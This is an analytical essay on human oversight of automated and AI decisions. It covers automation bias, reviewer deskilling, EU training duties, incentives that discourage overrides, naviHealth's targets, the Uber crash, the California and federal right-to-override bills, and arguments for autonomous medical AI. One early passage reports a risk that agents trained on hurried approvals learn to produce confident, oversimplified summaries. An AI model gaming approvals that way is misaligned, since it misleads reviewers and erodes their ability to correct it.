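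*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a person cannot approve every action of a long-running agent. An overseer can watch for exceptions instead, but needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from one that is merely unusual. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that users could intervene usefully only if they knew the agent's limits, could see what it was doing and could control it, all before a small departure from their goal became a serious failure. Passi and Singh want the agent's builders and the organisations that deploy it to share responsibility for making this possible.

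One remedy is to ask for approval less often and show the reviewer more each time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. Consequential actions would still need explicit approval, and ordinary software could check anything that doesn't require judgement. In the benefits example, the caseworker might approve only refusals and demands for repayment. If there are 15 of these a day, she can spend ten minutes on each and finish in two and a half hours. The agency can also have separate software block these actions until she approves them, so the agent doesn't have to recognise when to stop.

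This arrangement can still miss an early mistake. If the agent copies the wrong person's wages into a file, a refusal letter written days later will still match the file. To catch the error, the caseworker needs to see where the figure came from and may have to contact the employer.

Developers often use people's approvals to judge and train their systems. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely over time. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't document a system that has gone through the whole cycle.

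### Knowing the subject, the system and oneself

A certificate shows that a reviewer attended a course. Whether she can recognise a wrong output depends on three kinds of knowledge.

A reviewer has to know the subject. An investigator who understands how people earn wages could have doubted Michigan's averaging method. The reviewer also has to know how the system fails, including which groups it serves badly, which of its data go out of date and what it does when information is missing. She should also know her own tendencies, such as automation bias, and notice when her attention is slipping.

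People who oversee an automated system need to understand how it works, even if they are experts in the subject. Many pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX knew little about MCAS, software that could automatically push the plane's nose down. According to the EDPS, limited transparency and inadequate training meant that pilots hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

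Experiments suggest that training can reduce over-reliance, but only partly. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, tested people alone and in pairs on a simulated flight task. Teaching them about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind.

Letting people experience a system's failures may work better than describing them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated technical plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, though still not all of it. An agency could similarly have new caseworkers work through past cases that its system got wrong.

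A more recent trial shows that doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult a language model's recommendations on six written cases, but for half the doctors, the recommendations on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

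These were small studies in artificial settings, and none followed people long enough to show whether the benefits last. They give employers a reason to train reviewers, but not to assume that trained reviewers will catch the errors.

### Losing the skill

Reviewers can also lose skills, because a system that does most of the work gives them less practice. The most-discussed evidence comes from colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the tool and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

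This quick drop among experienced doctors is worrying, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Busier clinics could also have contributed. Doraiswamy and Benioff (2025), in *AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can’t Replace Your Doctor*, report that the researchers think doctors became so used to the tool that they were less focused without it. If that is right, doctors may be able to reverse this lapse of attention more easily than a true loss of skill.

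The finding matters because a reviewer is most useful when the AI is wrong. A doctor who has become worse at finding polyps unaided will also be worse at finding those the tool misses. Overall results may still be better with the tool, as in Sweden's MASAI trial, but patients whose growths it misses have less protection than before.

Mitchell and colleagues make a more general claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise a capable system practise less, lose track of the details and become least able to step in when it matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim with research on other kinds of automation, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own reports that supervising coding agents is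 stultifying. Theirs is a position paper. The evidence makes the general claim likely but doesn't show how quickly a caseworker or loan officer would lose her skills.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it applies less to a reviewer who sees one finished recommendation at a time.

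To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and training in how to assess AI outputs critically and recognise one's own fatigue. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, practising without it on live cases means worse decisions for some people. An agency can avoid this by using closed cases for practice. A hospital can't repeat a colonoscopy for practice, but it can have the doctor look first and switch on the tool afterwards. Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend the same order for reading brain scans, after a test in which an AI tool helped radiologists find subtle damage but also raised false alarms.

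### What remains of Europe's AI literacy duty

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required developers and deployers of AI systems to give their staff some training. The original version required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that people who operate AI systems had sufficient "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

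The European Union compromised in Regulation 2026/1744. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. The change is fairly small because the original duty already required only an organisation's best efforts, but employers can now more easily comply by offering a course without checking what anyone learned.

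Article 26 of the AI Act still includes a stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, but that requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a European lender can meet its training duty under the Act with a general course on AI, even if its loan officers never learn which applicants the lender's model tends to get wrong.

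## Incentives, blame and protection from retaliation

A trained loan officer with enough time and full authority to override the AI may still approve an output she doubts, because agreeing is easier and safer for her. A decision can have very different consequences for the reviewer and the applicant.

### What each choice costs the reviewer

The reviewer can agree with the AI or override it, and the AI can be right or wrong. The table shows her average loss in each of these four cases, in invented points, at a workplace that checks overrides more closely than approvals.

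| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She agrees | 0 | 5 (a 10% chance that the error comes to light and costs her 50) |
| She overrides | 14 (4 for the extra work, plus a 50% chance that her manager spots her mistake, which costs her 20) | 4 (the extra work) |

Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI is wrong. On average, she would lose 0.8 × 5 = 4 points by agreeing and 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6 points by overriding, so she is better off approving an output that she believes is probably wrong.

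If *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, overriding is better for her only when 5*p* is greater than 14(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, which means she must be more than 93% sure the AI is wrong. If overriding took no extra work, 67% would be enough. If the extra work counted as 6 points against her instead of 4, she would be better off agreeing with the AI even when she was certain it was wrong.

The imbalance is realistic because overrides leave a record, while most wrong approvals of the AI's recommendations are never discovered. Few people appeal, so a reviewer who approves a wrongful refusal will probably never hear about it. If she correctly overrides a refusal, her manager may notice only that she worked more slowly and that the payout was larger.

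Conscience also affects what reviewers do. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong risk scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, and many nurses and caseworkers would accept some trouble to protect a patient or claimant. But a safeguard is weak if it works only when reviewers act against their own interests, especially if they have to do so several times a day.

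Throughput targets can limit how many errors a reviewer corrects, even if she notices all of them. Suppose she must finish 100 cases in a seven-hour day. Agreeing with the AI takes three minutes, while overriding it takes 25 because she has to write a justification and get it approved. She can override five cases and still meet the target, since 95 × 3 + 5 × 25 = 410 minutes, but a sixth would take her past the 420 minutes in her day. If the AI gets ten of the 100 cases wrong, she can correct at most half of the errors and still meet the target, however good her judgement is.

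Nurses and other health workers described similar pressures to Liz Ortega, a member of California's state assembly. They told her that their bosses expected them to follow AI outputs, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*. Ortega calls this a "double bind" because workers get the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override one.

### A target of 1%

The best-known example of a target that rewards agreement with software comes from naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer. NaviHealth managed care for older patients who needed time in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Its nH Predict software compared each patient with past patients to predict how long she would need to stay.

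In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth's case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the software's predictions, and later narrowed this to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if a patient qualified for more care under Medicare's rules.

In one of STAT's cases, 1% of the predicted time was only about four hours. The software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of treatment, and her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. She was in severe pain and could not dress herself. A federal judge later ruled that she had been entitled to more than three weeks of further treatment.

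Even if managers applied the target to a whole caseload, it would leave little room for unusual patients. For 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, 1% of the total is 3.4 days. A case manager who gave one patient an extra week would have to send others home early or miss her target. She could depart from any single prediction by making up the difference elsewhere, but she would miss the target if she decided that the predictions were generally too short and acted on it.

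UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and that doctors base refusals on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Doctors may sign the refusals, but if the reported target is real, the case managers who prepared the cases had a strong reason to make them match the prediction before a doctor saw them.

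Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on how often patients won their appeals. That figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong overall. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would make an employee very unlikely to have a wrong refusal challenged.

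In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the company kept that promise. As in the Cigna case, the judge did not decide whether software had replaced the doctors or whether the refusals were wrong.

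### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when the system fails, the operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over what it did. This protects the people who designed the system and decided how to use it.

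On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

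Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before the software reacted to an emergency. Some months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash. Investigators concluded that she had been watching a television programme on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency about the automation.

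Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had control in the last few seconds and an attentive operator could probably have stopped the car. But she had no say over the disabled brakes, the missing colleague or the long shifts in which almost nothing happened. People are bad at watching for rare failures, which is what Uber relied on her to do. One can hold her responsible for looking at her phone and still think it wrong that only she faced charges.

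This way of assigning blame also affects how the next system is built. If a company expects its operator to take most of the blame for a failure, it has less reason to spend money on better brakes or a second operator. The operator has a strong reason to be careful but cannot fix the design.

### Who pays when a medical AI is wrong

American doctors worry about ending up in Vasquez's position. In most states, health care providers remain liable if a patient is harmed while the provider is using an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes him describing a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents.

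The American Medical Association (AMA) wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association's October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that determine which side pays if a patient sues. A hospital that has agreed to cover a developer's losses may have to pay for a design fault it could not have found.

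Doctors are also seeking a shield against liability for AI mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). If the shield protected only doctors who follow the AI, it would reduce the penalty for agreeing with a wrong output, perhaps to zero, in which case overriding the AI would never be worthwhile in the payoff table. A shield that moved liability to developers would have the same effect on doctors, but it would at least give developers a reason to prevent errors.

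Some responsibility may already be shifting. Tanner reports that Utah is considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for a system's errors has its own incentive to check how often they happen.

### When heavier penalties backfire

One response to careless approvals is to punish reviewers more severely for the errors they miss. Suppose the employer in the payoff table raises the blame for a missed error from 50 points to 500. The reviewer now loses 50 points on average when she agrees with a wrong output, so she does better by overriding whenever she sees more than a 23% chance that the AI is wrong. She will reject many outputs that she thinks are probably right.

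The employer could make the punishment for wrong overrides ten times as heavy too. She would then override only when she was more than 69% sure, which is closer to what her employer presumably wants. But in a difficult case, either choice could now ruin her. She might pass such cases to a colleague or look for another job. She would also have a good reason not to write down her doubts. If she approved an output that turned out to be wrong, a note saying "I wasn't sure about this one" would be the best evidence against her.

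Penalties can instead fall on the company that promises human oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a provider that sells expert work produced with AI and says that capable people can take over when the AI fails. Clients cannot check this claim, because the work looks the same either way until something goes wrong. The provider can make the claim credible by promising to pay a large sum if a failure is proved, since that promise is much more expensive for a provider whose people cannot rescue a failing job.

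The sum the provider promises to pay for a proven failure has to be larger than the client's loss, because clients cannot prove every failure. If each failure costs a client €100,000 and she can prove half of them, the provider must promise €200,000 for her to break even on average. Failures are harder to prove if the same underlying AI model both produces the work and checks it, because it will tend to make the same mistakes in both roles.

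However, courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that greatly exceeds the actual loss. In this model, if courts will enforce only €100,000, a promise to pay that penalty is too small to distinguish a provider with a capable human team from one with a token reviewer. Clients then won't pay extra for real oversight, so the low penalty leaves providers with no commercial reason to maintain it.

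English courts may enforce a sum larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they would recognise human backup as such an interest only where promises of this kind could work, which depends on how much people expect the courts to enforce. Expectations therefore tend to be self-fulfilling. With the model's figures for England, the expected multiple rises to four if it starts above 1.77 times the loss. If it starts lower, it falls to one and the promises become useless. Insurers could cause such a fall by withdrawing cover for AI, because providers could no longer afford large promises. If the withdrawal lasted long enough, restoring the cover would not reverse the fall.

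The core of the mathematics is machine-checked, so the doubts are about the assumptions. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, chose the figures to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from court decisions. Bauer also knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. The model also leaves out individual reviewers and the penalties they face. It is still a useful argument for making organisations pay when they fail to provide the oversight they promised, because they decide how many reviewers to hire and how to treat them.

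### Two bills on the right to override

Two American bills tried to change the consequences health workers face for disagreeing with AI. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), S. 2997, in October 2025. It went to the Senate's health committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. California's AB 2575, which Ortega wrote, passed the state legislature in August 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), a legislative tracker page that reproduces the bill's text.

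| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Health professionals, including insurers' staff who decide on coverage | Workers providing direct patient care |
| Protected choice | Overriding the AI | Overriding or relying on the AI |
| When punishment is illegal | If the employer acts "because" of the override | If it is "based solely on" the choice |
| Data about a worker's overrides | Limits on sharing | No rule |
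| Failure to override as a developer's excuse | No rule | Not a complete defence |
| Enforcement | Federal penalties and private lawsuits | Complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner |

The federal bill would prohibit employers from retaliating against a professional for a legitimate override, whether by dismissal or by lesser measures such as a worse schedule, a poor performance review or a denied promotion. It would protect overrides that the professional, acting within the scope of her practice, judges appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. It would also protect people who complain about violations or discuss them with a colleague. Because the bill extends to professionals who decide on coverage for a health plan, it could protect doctors at an insurer like Cigna and probably many case managers like naviHealth's. AB 2575 almost certainly would not protect either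 group, since neither provides direct patient care.

AB 2575 protected workers who relied on the AI as well as those who overrode it, addressing both halves of Ortega's double bind. Its weak point was the word "solely", because a hospital that wanted to punish a nurse for an override could look for a second reason, such as late paperwork. However, a hospital could not defend itself by pointing to a policy that told staff to accept the AI's outputs.

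The two bills also differ in how much a violation could cost. Under the federal bill, the *Right to Override Act*, the Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue, and courts could award back pay and between $5,000 and $20,000 in statutory damages for each illegal punishment. AB 2575 relied on the Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated a complaint, ordered temporary relief, issued a citation or gone to court.

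### Who may see the override record

The U.S. Senate bill defines override data as any data about whether professionals follow an AI's outputs. Employers would need a policy that forbids sharing such data about a particular professional, or about a group small enough that its members could be identified. Exceptions cover telling a patient about a decision in their care and legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or violations of the law.

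This rule bears directly on the naviHealth allegations, because managers can't discipline a worker for straying more than 1% from a prediction without a record of how far she strayed. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether it would stop managers from opening the record themselves.

Limits on override data also make it harder for an employer to check whether its reviewers catch errors. The employer needs to compare their overrides with the correct answers, and to identify reviewers who approve everything or reject good advice. The bill lets employers study how the AI performs, and they could still look at overrides across a large department, but in a clinic with two doctors, almost any breakdown would identify somebody. Limiting the use of the data for discipline, with an exception for training and audits, might protect workers with less loss of information.

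### Stopping developers from blaming the reviewer

AB 2575's other main clause was about lawsuits by injured patients. In American law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm, so the defendant is no longer liable. If software recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse gives it, the developer might argue that she should have noticed, and that her failure to override the software was the real cause of the injury.

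The bill would have barred developers, and hospitals that select or deploy such software, from using this argument to escape liability altogether. They could still have argued that the nurse was partly at fault, or shown that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the hospital about the software's limits. A jury could have found the nurse 20% responsible and the developer 80%. That seems sensible, because it lets the court consider what each of them could have done.

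The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), a legislative analysis, explains that California already forbids defendants to argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. With both rules in force, a developer could not have put all the blame on the system or on the last person to use it. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United, whose California affiliate co-sponsored the bill, argued that it would stop companies from scapegoating health workers.

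The legislature removed one useful part of the bill before passing it. The June version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Health care services* (2026), would have let health workers ask for a list of the AI systems in use and a summary of each one's known risks, limits and validation. A nurse who knows that a tool does badly with children can defend overriding it for a child much more easily than one who only has a bad feeling about the output.

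### The case against protecting overrides

Hospitals, insurers, business groups and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed AB 2575. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators on behalf of this coalition, argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software, and that some would ignore potentially life-saving information. It said a hospital could face liability for disciplining a clinician, or even reviewing her work, after her override harmed a patient. The letter also objected to the cost of the disclosure duties, which were not in the final bill.

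The objection about discipline is serious. Hospitals learn from mistakes partly by having doctors and nurses review each other's cases, and a hospital that couldn't act on what it found would put later patients at risk. Ortega replied in Capitol Weekly that workers would still have to meet the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the law requires of a competent professional. The final text supports this, because it kept that duty and the duty to follow the employer's written procedures, and protected workers only from punishment based solely on the override or reliance.

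Discipline for poor care can be hard to separate from punishment for overriding an AI system. If a nurse ignores a sepsis warning and the patient dies, the hospital may say it is disciplining her for poor care, while she says it is punishing her for the override. Somebody has to decide which is true, and a cautious hospital might avoid the dispute by not disciplining a careless nurse.

Protection could also make decisions less accurate overall. The reviewer in the earlier example cut a system's error rate from 5% to 3.95% by catching 40% of its errors while wrongly overriding only 1% of its correct outputs. If legal protection made her bolder, she might catch 60% of the errors but wrongly override 4% of the correct outputs. The error rate would then be 5.8%, worse than the AI alone. If she instead wrongly overrode only 1.5% of the correct outputs, the error rate would fall to about 3.4%.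 Nobody has measured which of these outcomes a law like AB 2575 would produce, and the answer probably depends on how good the software is and how much the reviewer knows that isn't available to the software.

This is a good argument for allowing some scrutiny of overrides, but a poor one for letting employers punish disagreement itself. An employer can examine whether a nurse had sound reasons for overriding the software, and do the same when she agreed with it. If it investigates only overrides, agreeing with the software becomes the safe choice again.

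### Newsom's veto

Even before it reached the governor, the bill failed once in the state senate. According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), it received 18 votes in favour and 10 against on 28 August, short of the 21 it needed. Senators agreed to reconsider it and passed it three days later, after further amendments.

*California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a post on the medicine and AI blog Nonalgorithmic, reports Newsom's objection that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. In an attempt to meet this concern, the final text had said that the commissioner did not have to determine whether a worker had met the standard of care, which would remain a job for medical boards and courts. But the commissioner would still have had to judge whether poor care was the employer's real reason or a pretext, which is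 difficult without some view of the care. Labour officials face similar disputes in other skilled trades, so this seems more a reason to have them consult medical experts than to have no protection.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the veto message did not discuss the rule about superseding causes. That rule would not have involved the Labor Commissioner, and the legislature could pass it separately.

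Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had made a priority. The other two, which he vetoed, would have protected health workers. One of the new laws prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). A human manager can still dismiss a nurse for overriding an AI without breaking that law.

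Newsom also signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs their care. A hospital that routinely punished overrides might well breach this duty. But the law lacks the specific protection from retaliation that AB 2575 offered, so a nurse who lost her job for exercising her judgement would have to rely on general employment law.

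## The case for relying on other safeguards

Training, time and legal protection all make a reviewer more likely to correct an AI system's mistakes. Some critics still think a reviewer should not be the main safeguard. Green argues that requiring a reviewer helps governments adopt systems they ought to reject. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that medical AI will soon be so good that a doctor assigned to correct it will mostly add mistakes.

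### Why Green distrusts human oversight

Green's case against policies that require a person to oversee each decision has six steps:

1. Governments allow risky algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the harm in place.
4. It still reassures legislators and the public, so governments adopt algorithms that they might otherwise reject.
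5. When an algorithm does harm, agency leaders and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.
6. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as their main protection.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County often resisted wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County did better than the risk tool would have done alone. But Green's argument mostly depends on a weaker claim, that nobody should assume oversight works until someone has tested it, and the experiments support that well.

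It is harder to show that human oversight leads governments to adopt bad systems, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Green's evidence is how officials defend their tools. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people worried about its limits. Wisconsin's supreme court relied on judges' discretion to make up for the flaws of the COMPAS risk score, then upheld a sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

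The point about blame is easier to document. In 2020 Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and so did the police chief. He cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" even though, according to Green, he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A tool that is right once in 25 searches might still help detectives, but only if they treat its matches as tips, and the chief was responsible for making sure they did.

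Green also argues that some tools would be unjust even with perfect reviewers. If police use facial recognition to track people at protests, a reviewer who removes every false match makes the surveillance more accurate and harder to oppose. This argument doesn't apply to every system, though, since few people would object to an accurate model for finding underpaid benefit claims.

### Approval before use

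Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. Green considers some uses, including facial recognition and predictive policing, unacceptable however accurate the tool is. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs, and whether rigorous tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair. The code, training data and development process must be open to inspection, and algorithms used in higher-stakes decisions must meet a higher standard.

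| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely automated | Mostly or entirely human, using the algorithm only as far as research shows it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely human, using the algorithm only as far as research shows it helps | Entirely human |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency must also plan how to monitor them afterwards. Finally, it publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to allow the algorithm. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the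 council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting.

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city found that an early version wrongly flagged too many applicants without Dutch nationality, and reweighted the training data to correct this. Tests on old data suggested that the correction had worked. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who opposed the project. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The city abandoned it that November, before it came into routine use. A procedure that ended with the tests on old data would have approved the model.

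Other cities' experience is less encouraging. San Diego's 2022 surveillance ordinance covered hundreds of technologies the city already used, and the council narrowed it in early 2024 after departments struggled with the workload. The council had also approved streetlight cameras and number plate readers for the police in August 2023, against the advice of its privacy board. Detroit's civilian police board approved rules for facial recognition in 2019, but in 2023 police used a match to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

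Delay also does harm if the new system is better than what it would replace. Suppose an agency gets 10% of its 100,000 yearly decisions wrong, and a new tool would reduce that to 7%. Each month of hearings then leads to 250 more wrong decisions. This is a reason to decide quickly on simple, low-risk tools, but a weak reason to skip the tests, because without them nobody knows whether the tool's error rate is 7% or 13%.

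Agencies may also gain control of the process, since they write the justification, often with a vendor's help, and elected councils tend to trust their police and welfare departments. Publishing the report gives opponents information they can use, but New York's hiring audits showed that publication is not much use if nobody has to respond to the findings.

Green's proposal also depends on the kind of experiment that critics call unrealistic. If laboratory studies can't show how caseworkers fail on an ordinary day, they can't show that caseworkers will succeed either. Running the first tests with members of the public makes the problem worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. An agency could therefore reject a tool that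 its own staff would have used well. A supervised pilot, like Amsterdam's, provides better evidence than these experiments.

Finally, the proposal covers only governments. A council can refuse to let its welfare department buy a model, but an insurer can adopt software without a public vote.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

Green accepts that too much human involvement can make a trustworthy algorithm's decisions worse. Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla apply that idea to medicine in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026. They disagree with the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, which hold that AI should only support doctors.

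Emanuel and colleagues claim that AI already equals or beats doctors at getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it. They add that where AI consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people working with AI. If so, a doctor who is there to correct the AI is likely to make care worse. They forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

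The argument covers thinking tasks, not surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures. It also excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). That synopsis and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describe the evidence.

| Task | AI | Doctors | Cases |
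|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 90% (Google's AMIE) | 37% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Ranking the right diagnosis first | 60% (OpenAI's o3) | 15.9% | 377 complex written cases, of which the doctors saw 302 |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 92% (GPT-4) | 76%, although they could use GPT-4 | Written cases based on real patients |
| Time to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days (a voice assistant) | More than 56 days | Randomised trial with real patients |

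These are large differences, though some of the comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. In another study, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as doctors who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. But the studies also used older AI models, which were considerably weaker than today's. According to NDTV, a 2026 study in *Nature* found that a system called Mira was right in 87.1% of more than 500 emergency department cases, compared with 78.1% for a panel of doctors reading the same records.

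Neal Khosla and his father, Vinod, who co-wrote the JAMA essay, have money at stake. Neal runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Vinod discloses the Curai investment in a later Khosla Ventures essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*. Doctors at Curai supervise AI assistants, so its present service is the hybrid kind that the JAMA essay predicts AI will overtake.

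Checking the paper's choice of evidence is more useful than trying to settle how much these interests influenced its argument. The paper sets aside a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, but the paper relies on results from GPT-4, which is now also outdated.

### Does adding a person make a better AI worse?

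The case for other safeguards is stronger when an AI is very accurate, because human review can then add more errors than it corrects. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Such an AI makes ten mistakes in 10,000 cases. A doctor who corrects five of them still makes the results worse overall if she wrongly changes more than five of the 9,990 correct decisions.

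The experiments mostly support this case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives detailed figures from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. Where people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis covers only generative AI and almost entirely different studies. Combinations again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone. Better AI may also make people careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

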